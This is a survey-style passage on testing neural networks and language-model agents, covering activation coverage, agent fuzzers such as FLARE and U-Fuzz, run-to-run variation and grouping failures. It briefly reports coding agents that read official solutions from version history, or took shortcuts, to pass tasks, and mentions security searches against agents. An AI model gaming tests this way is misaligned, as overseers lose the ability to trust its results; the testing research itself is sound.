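| Text generator trained on Shakespeare | Any of ten forbidden words | 6 words | 1 word |

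Ordinary testing did not reveal the first two failures. No image in the digit collection triggered the arithmetic error, and the two copies agreed on all 10,000 test images. In the third experiment, each method ran for 24 hours. Both methods made the text generator repeat a word too many times, so finding this easier failure did not require coverage guidance.

These are the most encouraging results for activation coverage, but they are very limited. Odena and Goodfellow deliberately put the unsafe arithmetic into the first network. The comparison on forbidden words used one run of each method, and fuzzers' results vary a great deal from run to run. All three networks were tiny even by 2018 standards. The experiments showed that the idea could work in some cases, and later researchers asked whether coverage was what made such searches succeed.

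### Full coverage after 25 images

One early objection was that neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy. Odena and Goodfellow cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which 25 randomly selected images gave close to 100% coverage of a digit recogniser. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites a similar figure and reports still finding failures after coverage had reached 100%. A fuzzer that kept only inputs with new coverage would stop adding to its corpus after a few dozen images.

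Pei and colleagues found the opposite. All 10,000 images in the digit test set covered only 58% to 84% of the units in their three digit recognisers. Their networks were different, but they had also set a high threshold of 0.75 for that measurement, and they found that coverage fell as the threshold rose. A tester can therefore make neuron coverage look nearly complete or far from complete by changing the threshold.

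### Whether raising coverage finds more failures

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, examined the common claim that testing and retraining a network to high coverage makes it more robust. A robust network resists adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. They trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each with adversarial examples from three attacks, for a total of 100 networks. They compared eight measures of coverage with two measures of robustness and 15 other metrics. Coverage and robustness were only weakly related, and raising coverage did not help improve robustness.

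This is evidence against the claim about retraining, but it doesn't show whether coverage helps a search. Retraining doesn't reliably remove failures the way a patch removes a bug, so a search could be very good at finding failures even if retraining doesn't fix them well.

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer, with projected gradient descent, an attack that uses the gradient to search directly for a wrong answer. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), DeepHunter was less effective. Retraining on DeepHunter's test cases also raised coverage without a matching improvement in the networks.

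Those results suggest that early researchers may have credited coverage with failures that the rest of the search found. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that adversarial examples are so common that a search designed to find them will succeed whatever else it rewards. DeepXplore's results fit this explanation, since it found more disagreements when its reward for coverage was turned off.

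Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a term that rewards neuron coverage, much like the last term in DeepXplore's formula, to two well-known attacks on image classifiers. Then they compared the resulting tests on how many defects they revealed, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes.

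In most of their configurations, higher coverage led to fewer defects found, less natural images, and answers concentrated in fewer classes. The first result agrees with DeepXplore's. The third is more damaging to the case for coverage, because variety was the main benefit Pei and colleagues claimed for it. One possible explanation is that the easiest way to activate a rarely used unit is to distort the image until it is unrecognizable, and a network may give the same few answers to most such images.

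### A test on language models

Nearly all of this work used image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same measures work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their main comparisons use the openly available models BERT (110 million weights), T5 (220 million) and LLaMA-2 (7 billion). All three are old and small by 2026 standards, though the results were similar across these sizes.

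They used 11 settings of the coverage measures:

- neuron coverage with thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75
- k-multisection coverage with 10, 50 and 100 sections
- boundary coverage and its stricter version
- NLC, with and without the rule that ignores inputs which lower the total
- causal coverage, which estimates which units influence which others and counts the links that the tests reveal

Eleven settings on each of three models make 33 configurations. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words), and each unit has a separate activation for every token. Ren and colleagues averaged each unit's activations over the whole text, which keeps the calculation manageable but can hide an unusual activation on a single word.

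The first experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors. For the classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing, the experiment began with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. Altering these texts produced one set that the model still got right and another that it got wrong. In one pair of questions, changing "How" to "Htow" had no effect on the model's answer, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" altered it. If coverage responds to errors, the second set should have added more coverage than the first.

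| Measure | LLaMA-2's type: harmless changes | LLaMA-2's type: errors | BERT's type: harmless changes | BERT's type: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | +1.9 | +4.1 | +2.4 | +2.6 |
| K-multisection, 100 sections | +3.8 | +4.2 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Boundary coverage | +21.6 | +22.1 | +19.3 | +19.8 |
| Causal coverage | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.0 |

The figures are percentage points of coverage added to that of the original 5,000 texts. Erroneous texts usually added slightly more. Ren and colleagues report an average difference of 0.32% in their summary, and their results section also gives 0.28%. The increases they list average 4.6 points for harmless changes and 4.8 for errors across all 33 configurations. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 configurations where they tested it, so it is probably real, but it is far too small to tell a tester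 which inputs are failures.

This is less of a problem for a fuzzer than it sounds, because edge coverage doesn't detect crashes either, as the weekday function showed. AFL uses edges to tell new runs from repeats, and the oracle detects failures.

Ren and colleagues' next two experiments show that activation coverage can do a similar job. They compared 5,000 real texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small number of texts. A useful measure should rank the real texts first, then a very large set of altered copies, then a smaller one. The measures produced this order in 26 of the 33 configurations. Boundary and causal coverage were correct on every model, while the two versions of NLC were correct in three out of six cases. On translation and summarisation, the measures ranked the sets correctly in 18 of 22 cases.

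The other experiment compared coverage on three sets of texts: 2,500 from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage should rise at each step, and it did in 30 of the 33 configurations. Some of the exceptions used low thresholds, where coverage was already too close to 100% to rise further.

So coverage can usually distinguish a set of many different texts from a set of many versions of the same few. This helps when a search keeps reusing one successful prompt and changing only the characters' names. But comparing the texts directly might do the same with much less computation and without access to the model's activations.

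### What guidance added

The last experiment tested coverage as a guide for search. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 mutated texts from 1,000 originals by methods such as replacing words with synonyms and changing tenses. The guided versions of the search put a text back in the queue for further mutation if it raised coverage. They recorded texts that changed the model's answer as failures and, as in AFL, did not mutate these again.

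| Rule for keeping texts | Failures in 10,000 texts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | Not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Boundary coverage, high values only | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Any of the three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The paper gives the gain from guidance as 4.56% in its summary and 3.35% in its introduction. The results support the first figure, which is in percentage points. Failures rose from 15.89% of the texts to 20.45%, a relative increase of 29%. That gain required all three measures together. Neuron coverage alone added 15 failures in 10,000, a difference that could easily be chance.

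A 29% gain would be useful, but the comparison may overstate how much of it came from coverage. As Ren and colleagues describe it, random mutation altered only the original texts, while the guided search also altered texts it had already changed. Some of the guided search's failures could therefore contain several edits, while the random ones contained one. Extra edits are more likely to change the model's answer, but they are also more likely to change the sentence's meaning, in which case the new answer may not be a mistake. Comparing the guided search with one that kept altered texts for further mutation at random, and equally often, would show how much of the gain came from coverage.

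The paper gives no running time for random mutation, so it is unclear how many failures that method would have found in the same 265 seconds. On translation and summarisation, the three measures together took more than two hours but found inputs that damaged the output more. Those inputs lowered BLEU, a score for how closely a text matches a reference version, by an average of 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random mutation.

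These are counts of failing texts, not distinct weaknesses, so they can mislead just as counts of unique crashes can. The 456 extra failures could include many new weaknesses or none.

### Why a threshold is a poor substitute for a branch

A programmer writes a branch because the program has to handle two cases differently, for example by skipping a leading "#" if there is one. Nobody designs a unit in a network to behave differently when its activation exceeds 0.75, and activations of 0.74 and 0.76 have almost the same effect on the computation that follows.

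The choice of threshold can nevertheless change the result completely. These are the shares of units that the same 5,000 texts covered in Ren and colleagues' experiments:

| Threshold | LLaMA-2 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.6% | 100% | 99.1% |
| 0.5 | 60.3% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| 0.75 | 37.1% | 83.0% | 70.1% |

Nothing about LLaMA-2 determines whether those texts tested nearly all of it or little more than a third.

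Zero is a less arbitrary threshold in some networks, because many units pass on nothing when their sum is negative. But a unit just above zero passes on very little, so crossing the threshold hardly changes the network's output. Kim and colleagues see this as a basic difference from testing code, which comes in separate pieces that a test either runs or doesn't. Networks have no such pieces, so any coverage measure for them must either set its own thresholds, as neuron coverage does, or do without them and lose the properties that make coverage usable, as NLC does.

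Edges have another advantage that activations may lack. In the "salt" program, each new edge brings the fuzzer closer to the crash, but activating one more unit in a network doesn't necessarily bring the search closer to a failure. It may only mean that the input is a little different, which would explain why activation coverage tracks variety fairly well but finds few extra failures.

A tester with full access to an image classifier can also follow the gradient, which shows how to change the input to make a wrong answer more likely. The gradient is a better guide than coverage because it measures progress towards a failure. Fuzzers for ordinary programs came to depend on coverage partly because they have no gradient to follow. The case for coverage is stronger where gradients are harder to use, as with text, which a search can change only a whole character or word at a time. But measuring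 activations requires the same access to the model's internals as computing gradients, so someone who can only send prompts and read answers can do neither.

### Learned features as units of coverage

A coverage signal built from single units and thresholds is arbitrary, so researchers have looked for better building blocks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of features. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a style of writing. Only a few are active on any given text, so deciding whether a feature is present is less arbitrary than setting a threshold on an ordinary unit.

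*Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage as the share of the features relevant to a task that appear in a set of texts, and uses it to generate more varied data. It also considers sorting texts into clusters by overall similarity and counting the clusters. If two features belong to the same cluster, a text with only one of them makes both seem covered. The paper proves that a cluster-based measure can therefore be wrong about which features are missing. This result follows largely from defining coverage by features, so it doesn't show that features are a better guide to anything else.

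*Less is Enough* is about producing data, which is a different task from finding prompts that make a model misbehave, so it does not show that features are a better guide to failures. A test of that would run a search guided by features and a random search with the same number of prompts, then count the distinct failures each one found.

Counting features separately could also miss failures that depend on a combination of features. For example, a model might have one feature for fiction and another for chemistry, and give dangerous instructions only when a prompt combines the two. A love story and a homework question about acids would cover both features, so the search would discard a later prompt about a chemist in a novel unless that prompt immediately caused a failure. Counting pairs of features would solve this, but 10,000 features make about 50 million pairs, and nearly every prompt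 would contain a pair that no earlier prompt had. The corpus would fill with near-copies, as AFL's would if it recorded whole paths through a program.

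## Using the behaviour of language-model agents as feedback

Activations are hard to interpret and testers often can't access them, but many systems built on language models also take actions that a tester can record. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web search, a calendar or a file system. A program sends the model a request, runs the tool that the model names in its reply, and returns the result, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. The sequence of tool calls, such as "search mail, read file, send mail", describes a run, and a fuzzer can keep any input that produces a new sequence.

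Edge coverage would miss most differences in an agent's behaviour, because the surrounding program runs much the same loop whether the model reads a file or deletes it. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *VeriGrey* that a search for security flaws in agents reached 70.7% of its goals with sequences of tool calls as feedback, and 59.6% without them.

### Listing what a team of agents can do

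FLARE, a fuzzer by Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), tests multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. One of its targets, ShortsMaker, produces short videos. A script writer agent passes text to a voice actor and a graphic designer, and a director assembles the video and ends the run. The developers chose a setting that stops any agent from speaking twice in a row. After assembling the video, the director couldn't speak again to end the run, so the system looped without crashing.

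FLARE begins by giving a language model the application's source code, including the agents' prompts, and notes on how the underlying framework works. The model writes a specification, which covers the agents' tasks, their use of tools, the order in which they depend on each other and how a run should end. It also produces two lists of behaviours:

- **Within agents:** the separate tasks in each agent's instructions. The director has two, making the video and ending the run. FLARE adds three kinds of misbehaviour, which are saying nothing for three turns, carrying on after the run should have ended, and drifting away from the assigned task.
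- **Between agents:** every permitted order in which the agents can act. ShortsMaker has one if the order is fixed. It has two if the agents decide who goes next, since the voice and the pictures can come in either order.

After each run, a language model reads the log and marks which listed behaviours occurred and which permitted order the run followed. If the run raises coverage on either list, FLARE becomes more likely to choose the same seed and kind of mutation again, and otherwise it becomes less likely to.

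FLARE's mutations keep the user's task the same, because a new task would need a new specification. They change an agent's temperature (how randomly its model chooses words), the model behind an agent, or the order of the agents. Some of the failures FLARE finds may therefore occur only with a model or temperature that the developers never chose.

Two more language-model agents act as the oracle. One compares a condensed log with the specification and reports violations, and the other checks those reports. They repeat this until they agree or reach the round limit.

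### What FLARE found

Hui and colleagues tested 16 small open-source applications built with the AutoGen framework. They compared FLARE with LLM-Fuzzer, which uses a language model to rewrite the user's request, and with Frelatage and PythonFuzz, two coverage-guided fuzzers for ordinary Python programs.

| | FLARE | LLM-Fuzzer | Frelatage | PythonFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours covered within agents | 91.4% | 90.1% | 82.1% | 79.1% |
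| Same, leaving out the three kinds of misbehaviour | 100% | 100% | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Crashes | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Other failures | 56 | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

FLARE also covered 96.9% of the permitted orders, compared with 87.4% for the best of the others. Of the 56 failures it found that did not involve a crash, 25 were tasks done wrongly, 16 involved tools, 11 were runs that ended badly or not at all, and 4 were agents acting out of turn. In one case, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome used data for Milan.

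The other fuzzers could detect only crashes, so they may have triggered many of the same failures without anyone noticing. Running FLARE's judges on their logs would have shown whether they did. Hui and colleagues also report no results for FLARE without coverage feedback, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributed. When they replaced the language model inside FLARE, GPT-4.1, with Gemini 3 Pro, the number of failures rose from 56 to 67 while coverage fell on both lists. The number of failures may therefore depend at least as much on the judge as on the search. Human reviewers found 61 of the 64 parts of the specifications correct, but the paper does not report what share of the failures were false alarms.

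The coverage figures also have problems. FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer both covered every intended behaviour within agents, so that measure could not rise any further, as often happened with neuron coverage. Only misbehaviours were left to cover, and an application that never misbehaves cannot reach 100% coverage.

The model probably drew up a different list of behaviours for each fuzzer, so the fuzzers' scores may not share a denominator. On an application called Joke Maker, FLARE covered 77.8% of behaviours, LLM-Fuzzer 75% and PythonFuzz 90%. These look like 7 out of 9, 6 out of 8 and 9 out of 10, and a single list would need at least 180 entries to produce all three.

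### Why flipping bytes does badly

Flipping the last bit of the "R" in "Rome" turns it into "S", so "Analyse property listings in Rome" becomes "Analyse property listings in Some". A change like this can help when fuzzing a program that checks its input byte by byte, but an agent responds to what a request means. It will probably guess that the user meant Rome and do what it did for the original request, or ask for clarification.

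Repeated byte-level mutation turns a request into noise. Hui and colleagues found that this kind of mutation tended to cause formatting errors that stopped the agents from communicating with each other. On an application for analysing Italian property, PythonFuzz covered 21.1% of the behaviours within agents, while LLM-Fuzzer covered 94.1%.

To change what an agent does, a mutation usually has to change the request's meaning while keeping the request sensible. A language model can write such requests, but then the fuzzer explores only the kinds of changes that model generates. U-Fuzz limits this problem by choosing the kind of change first and using a language model, where necessary, only for the wording.

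### Retrieved memories as coverage

U-Fuzz tests agents that have persistent memory, a store of facts from earlier conversations. When a request arrives, the memory system retrieves the few records that seem most relevant and adds them to the model's input. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* that an agent can misuse a memory even when every record in it is correct. Suppose Emma lived in Chicago and has moved to Seattle. If the system ranks the Chicago record above the Seattle one, the agent may say that she still lives in Chicago.

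A seed consists of a snapshot of the memory and a question, such as "Where does Emma live?" U-Fuzz changes one of them at a time:

| Change | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | "Which city is Emma's home?" | Same answer |
| Ask for another stored fact | "Where does Bob live?" | Bob's city |
| Ask for a fact not in memory | "What is Emma's locker number?" | No answer |
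| Update a record | Emma moves to Seattle | Seattle |
| Delete a record | Remove Emma's city | No answer |
| Change an unrelated record | Bob takes up skiing | Same answer |

Each change U-Fuzz makes determines how the result should change, and U-Fuzz uses this expected difference as its oracle. It runs the original and changed versions on separate copies of the memory so that neither test can affect the other.

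Three signals guide the search. *Coverage* is the share of the retrieved records that no earlier run in the current round had retrieved. *Novelty* is 1 if the ranked list of retrieved records is new and 0 if it is not. *Divergence* applies only to rephrased questions and measures how much the ranking changed, with most weight on the top of the list. U-Fuzz keeps an input if it adds coverage or novelty, and gives priority to inputs with a high average score. If a rephrased question retrieves five records, one of them for the first time, in a new ranking with a divergence of 0.3, its score is

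$$\frac{0.2 + 1 + 0.3}{3} = 0.5.$$

The agent's success or failure does not affect what U-Fuzz keeps. Like AFL's rule, this stops the search from collecting variants of a failure simply because they fail.

Meng and colleagues compared U-Fuzz with other searches on four memory systems. Each cell below gives the number of unique failures after 8,000 runs on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, averaged over three repetitions. The brackets show the share of memories retrieved at least once.

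| Search | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 12.7 (40%) | 21.7 (24%) | 18.7 (27%) | 15.0 (34%) |
| Language model, no feedback | 22.0 (47%) | 29.7 (39%) | 27.3 (35%) | 26.0 (45%) |
| Memory coverage as the only feedback | 27.7 (59%) | 31.3 (54%) | 30.3 (47%) | 30.0 (65%) |
| U-Fuzz | 45.3 (62%) | 73.3 (55%) | 62.0 (46%) | 53.7 (67%) |

Averaged over the four systems, the search guided only by memory coverage reached 56% of memories but found only about 30 failures, while the language model without feedback reached 42% and found 26. U-Fuzz reached only slightly more memories (58%) but found about 59 failures. On Mem0 with a second set of conversations, the coverage-guided search reached 60% of memories and found 25 failures, while the language model without feedback reached 42% and found 26.

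A system that retrieves a record once may still miss it when the question is worded differently, much as fuzzers for ordinary programs often reach faulty code without triggering the bug.

Meng and colleagues removed the signals one at a time to see what each contributed. Coverage helped the search most in reaching new memories. Novelty and divergence mainly helped it find more failures among memories it had already reached. These results don't fully explain why U-Fuzz found twice as many failures as the coverage-guided search. U-Fuzz also tries every available change at least once before making extra variants, which may account for some of the difference, because the paper does not say whether the coverage-guided search did the same.

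Removing any of the six kinds of change also reduced the number of failures. A version that changed only the questions made faster progress at first but levelled off sooner than one that changed only the memory. On Mem0, the question-only version found 33 failures, the memory-only version found 27, and the full U-Fuzz found 45.

U-Fuzz can also work without seeing which records the system retrieved. It then keeps an input if the embedding of the agent's answer is far from those of all earlier answers. In a shorter test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, this version found more failures than random changes or an unguided language model. A tester who can only send prompts and read answers could use this signal.

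Coverage of retrieved text looks more useful in Kim, Pasini and Tonella's *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026). They tested systems that retrieve three passages from a document collection before answering. Choosing questions that retrieved new passages improved a standard score for finding distinct faults early by 10–25% over choosing at random. But they counted two failures as the same fault only if the retrieved passages overlapped by more than 80%, which for sets of three means all three had to match. A search that favours new passages will find more faults that count as distinct under this definition, even if they share a cause.

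### Who lists the behaviours

Someone has to choose what counts as a behaviour for an agent, whereas a compiler can number a program's edges without such a choice. FLARE leaves the choice to a language model, which can read instructions in plain English but may list different behaviours each time.

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) takes the list from the code. Its tool records every agent, every tool an agent may use, every tool it must not use, and every handover from one agent to another. An airline's customer-service system with three agents gave 13 items, and ten applications gave 403. The tests reached about 70% of the permitted uses of tools and 75% of the handovers. The list is repeatable, but it contains only what the developers declared. If they neither allowed nor forbade a tool for some agent, no test will cover that combination.

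*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (October 2026) instead looks at branches in the surrounding code that depend on the model's output. It found that existing tests exercised every outcome of only 9 of the 51 error-recovery branches. *Skill Coverage* (2026) turns an agent's instructions into constraints, each with a condition for when it applies and an expected behaviour. A language model, whose labels were first checked against human ones, then labels which constraints a run covered.

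Any fixed list can miss failures. Suppose an agent writes a financial report using the right tools in the right order but invents one of the figures. The run covers nothing new, so the fuzzer would not keep the input, even if a judge notices the mistake. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) uses an open-ended list, sorting test cases by the mechanism of the failure, its position in the task and the scenario. A test case with a new pair of mechanism and position counts as new immediately. If the pair is already recorded, a language model checks whether the scenario differs from those recorded before.

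U-Fuzz compares answers and needs no list of behaviours, so it can detect behaviour that nobody anticipated. But without a list, a tester can't tell what share of the behaviours a search has covered or which ones are missing. A tester could use a list with an "other" category for everything that doesn't fit, and read a sample of that category by hand.

### How finely to divide them

Suppose an office assistant has five tools: search, read, write, send and delete. If every sequence of up to three calls is a separate cell, the number of cells is

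$$5 + 5^2 + 5^3 = 155.$$

For sequences of up to six calls, it is

$$5 + 5^2 + 5^3 + 5^4 + 5^5 + 5^6 = 19{,}530.$$

A search with U-Fuzz's budget of 8,000 runs could fill most of the 155 cells if the agent can be made to produce those sequences, but it would fill less than half of the 19,530 even if every run were different. Most long runs would look new, so the corpus would fill up with inputs whose runs differ only by an extra search or a repeated read. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also notes that the space of possible runs grows rapidly with task length.

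Recording only which tool directly followed which gives 25 cells for runs of any length. AFL's edge coverage involves the same compromise and loses information in the same way. Suppose earlier runs went "read, write, search" and "write, search, send". A run that goes "read, write, search, send" contains no new pair, but it is the first in which the assistant reads a file and later sends a message. If the file was private, that combination could be the failure the tester is looking for.

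A fuzzer could also record the tools' arguments, because the sequence of calls is the same whether an agent deletes the right file or the wrong one. But arguments vary a lot even when nothing important has changed. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. Repeated runs of the same task scored 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments, where 1 means identical. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. A fuzzer that treated every new wording as a new behaviour would therefore report one almost every time it repeated an input.

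Yagubyan also found that tasks with a stable order of tools succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for tasks with a less stable order. Variation in the tools' arguments did not predict success, so the order of tools was more informative to record for these tasks. However, the tasks were mostly routine, such as scheduling a meeting, and a wrong argument might matter much more in other tasks.

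### The same input, run again

An ordinary program usually takes the same edges each time it runs on the same file, but an agent may not, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran each of four models ten times on the same 200 questions. Ten runs of one question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. So a fuzzer that only repeated its inputs would seem to be discovering new behaviour.

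An input that produces an unusual sequence in only one run out of ten can enter the corpus by luck. Most later runs won't reproduce the sequence, and its mutations may not either. Rerunning the input before keeping it gives an estimate of how often the sequence occurs, so the fuzzer can prioritise seeds that produce unusual sequences reliably.

Testers need to repeat runs when looking for failures, for the same reason. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. A tester who ran each scenario only once would have recorded each of those 16 as a pass or a failure.

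FuzzingBrain-Bench requires three matching crashes in three runs. A rule like this would have a seven in eight chance of rejecting an input that makes an agent fail half the time, although that failure rate is serious. Recording the rate makes more sense. Low rates take many runs to detect. A failure that occurs in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs, and a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

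Randomness affects comparisons between coding agents as well as between fuzzers. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of coding agent and model 52 times each on one task. Results varied more between identical runs than between the combinations' averages. When two combinations were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28–44% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

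The evaluation of U-Fuzz used only three repetitions, but U-Fuzz's lead over the coverage-guided search is several times larger than the variation between repetitions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 25 and 26 failures on Mem0 could easily be due to chance. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test once and present their results only as evidence that the method can work.

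If the fuzzer runs every input ten times, 8,000 runs cover only 800 inputs. It could instead run each input once and repeat only those that seem to fail or do something new. If one input in twenty gets ten more runs, 8,000 runs cover about 5,300 inputs. The fuzzer will still miss a behaviour that an input produces only occasionally, though similar inputs later in the search may give it another chance. *AgentAssay* (2026) adjusts the number of runs to how much an agent's behaviour varies, which reduces the runs needed for stable agents by a factor of four to seven.

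Variation between runs can also help a fuzzer find mistakes. In Mehta's experiment, the models answered 82–87% of questions correctly when ten runs produced at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% when they produced four or more. Much of this difference arises because hard questions cause both variation and mistakes, but variation still indicates where mistakes are more likely. A fuzzer guided by it would miss errors that an agent makes the same way every time, which were 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors.

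## Deciding when two model failures are the same

A search for failures in a language model or agent can find thousands, and the tester then has to work out how many separate problems they represent. Fuzzing researchers group crashes by the fix that stops them, and use stack traces until a fix exists. Neural networks don't have fixes or stack traces in the same form.

### What a model failure lacks

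Unlike a program that a sanitizer stops at its first memory error, an agent usually carries on after a mistake and may correct it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced where errors entered failed agent runs and compared the results with the labels that came with the runs. When it placed the fatal error later than the label did, the labelled step was usually a real mistake that the agents later repaired, and a different, uncorrected mistake caused the failure. Grouping those runs by their labelled step would mostly have grouped them by mistakes the agents had repaired.

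The tester may not even be sure that a run failed. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes coding agents that looked up the official solution in a project's version history instead of working it out. When shown such an action, Claude Opus 4.6 called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after it was given a report describing the exploit. Automatic checks can also miss failures. In *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote test tasks for agents and reviewed them. In 565 of 1,451 rounds of writing, the reviewer found that an agent could use a shortcut to pass without doing the work.

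Finally, the usual fix is more training, which can change many behaviours at once. There are still at least four ways to test whether two failures are the same:

| Two failures count as the same if | Procedure | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| They look alike from outside | Sort by outcome, such as "task incomplete" | Low | Merges different causes |
| Their descriptions are similar | Turn each text into an embedding and cluster | Low | Groups by topic |
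| The same parts of the network cause them | Switch parts off and see which failures stop | High, and needs the model's weights | Mistakes a part that affects many failures for their common cause |
| The same fix removes both | Train on some failures and test on others | High, with at least one training run per group | Gives an answer that depends on the fix |

### Sorting by symptom

Huang and colleagues sorted 961 agent failures into eight fixed symptom categories, then sorted the same failures by cause. The 264 failures in the "incomplete" category fell into 163 cause groups. Some agents had planned an action but never taken it, and others had kept researching until the run ended without creating the requested file. FLARE's failure types, such as runs that end badly, are also symptoms, so each type probably includes failures with different causes.

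Grouping failures by symptom can also separate failures that belong together. For example, one agent analyses a spreadsheet, another queries a database, and both forget to save the results. The missing files have different formats, but the mistake is the same.

A language model inferred the causes in this comparison by reading each run, so they are uncertain. Two people checked 30 failures, each paired with its own group's description and a similar description from another group. On average they accepted 90% of the correct descriptions and rejected 83% of the others. This supports the descriptions, but it does not test whether the method split one cause across several groups, which it may well have done, since it produced 163 groups for 264 failures.

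The number of groups also depends heavily on the method's settings. Huang and colleagues link pairs of failures that seem to share a cause, then check that the failures in each group are more similar to each other than to failures outside it. This produced 505 groups. Without the check there were only 23, one of which contained 650 of the 961 failures, because links between pairs form chains in which A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common. A much stricter check produced 665 groups, only 38 of which held more than one failure.

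A tester can check a proposed cause of a failure by trying to reproduce the failure in new tasks. Huang and colleagues tested 94 explanations, each on at least three new tasks that kept the suspected trigger and changed the subject, the data or the file format. The same error recurred in at least two thirds of the tasks for 20 explanations, in a smaller share for 26, and in none for 48. An explanation whose error never recurs is a poor label for a group of failures, because it may be wrong or may describe something peculiar to one task.

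### Clustering by text

GPTrace groups crashes well by clustering embeddings of crash reports, which name the functions involved. Descriptions of model failures seldom contain anything so specific. Zhong and colleagues found that the raw text of agents' actions can cluster by the project the agent was working on instead of by what it was doing, so they have a language model summarise each action in general terms before clustering. *ProbeLLM* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding the model's answer and the checker's verdict to the text before embedding it.

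In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) compared automatic groupings of errors with human ones. They collected 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets, including translations and answers to medical questions, and grouped the errors in each dataset by hand. They also made artificial data with known groups by having GPT-4o reword each error in a set many times. The scores below are adjusted Rand indices, which are 1 when two groupings match exactly and about 0 when they agree no better than chance.

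| Method | Real errors | Artificial errors |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering of embeddings | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Density-based clustering of embeddings | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o, sorting one error at a time | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2 Flash, sorting all errors at once | 0.17 | 0.83 |

On real errors, clustering embeddings was hardly better than chance, though the embeddings came from BERT, which was already old, and newer ones might do better. The language models did better than clustering but still agreed poorly with people. All the methods also started from GPT-4o's explanations of the errors, only about two thirds of which matched the human explanation, so even a perfect sorter would have been working from some wrong explanations. People can also reasonably disagree about the right groups. In a pizza-ordering task, the human annotator separated wrong toppings from wrong variables, while the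 language model put both under mislabelled items.

Clustering settings can hide rare types of failure. *OmicsBench* (2026), which tests agents on biology research, clustered descriptions of failed attempts and required at least 60 descriptions per cluster. The 15 clusters held 54% of the failures. A type with only five examples could not have formed its own cluster. It would have been placed in a larger one or among the 46% left unclustered.

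*FailureScope* (2026) describes each task partly by which models fail it, and found this more informative for organising failures than the task's text. Two tasks that look unrelated may make the same models fail for the same reason. However, the evidence is based on how well the clusters of failures separated rather than on whether they matched known causes. The separation was also weak, with a silhouette score of 0.119 out of a maximum of 1.

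### Planting the cause in advance

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about causes by creating the failures themselves. This is common in work on image classifiers, where an error slice is a set of images that share a feature and that the classifier often gets wrong. In one error slice reported in *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), the image model BLIP tends to mistake black bears for sloth bears when something man-made, such as a zoo fence, is in the picture.

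The benchmark dcbench, which *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses, contains 886 classifiers with error slices that its makers defined in advance. Some slices come from a misleading correlation in the data, some from a rare kind of image and some from wrong labels. A method has to recover them from the classifier's mistakes. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores such methods by taking the ten most representative images from each slice that the method found. If $P_{10}(S_i^*, S_j)$ is the share of the ten images from found slice $j$ that belong to true slice $i$, and there are $n$ true slices, then

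$$\text{Precision@10} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j P_{10}(S_i^*, S_j).$$

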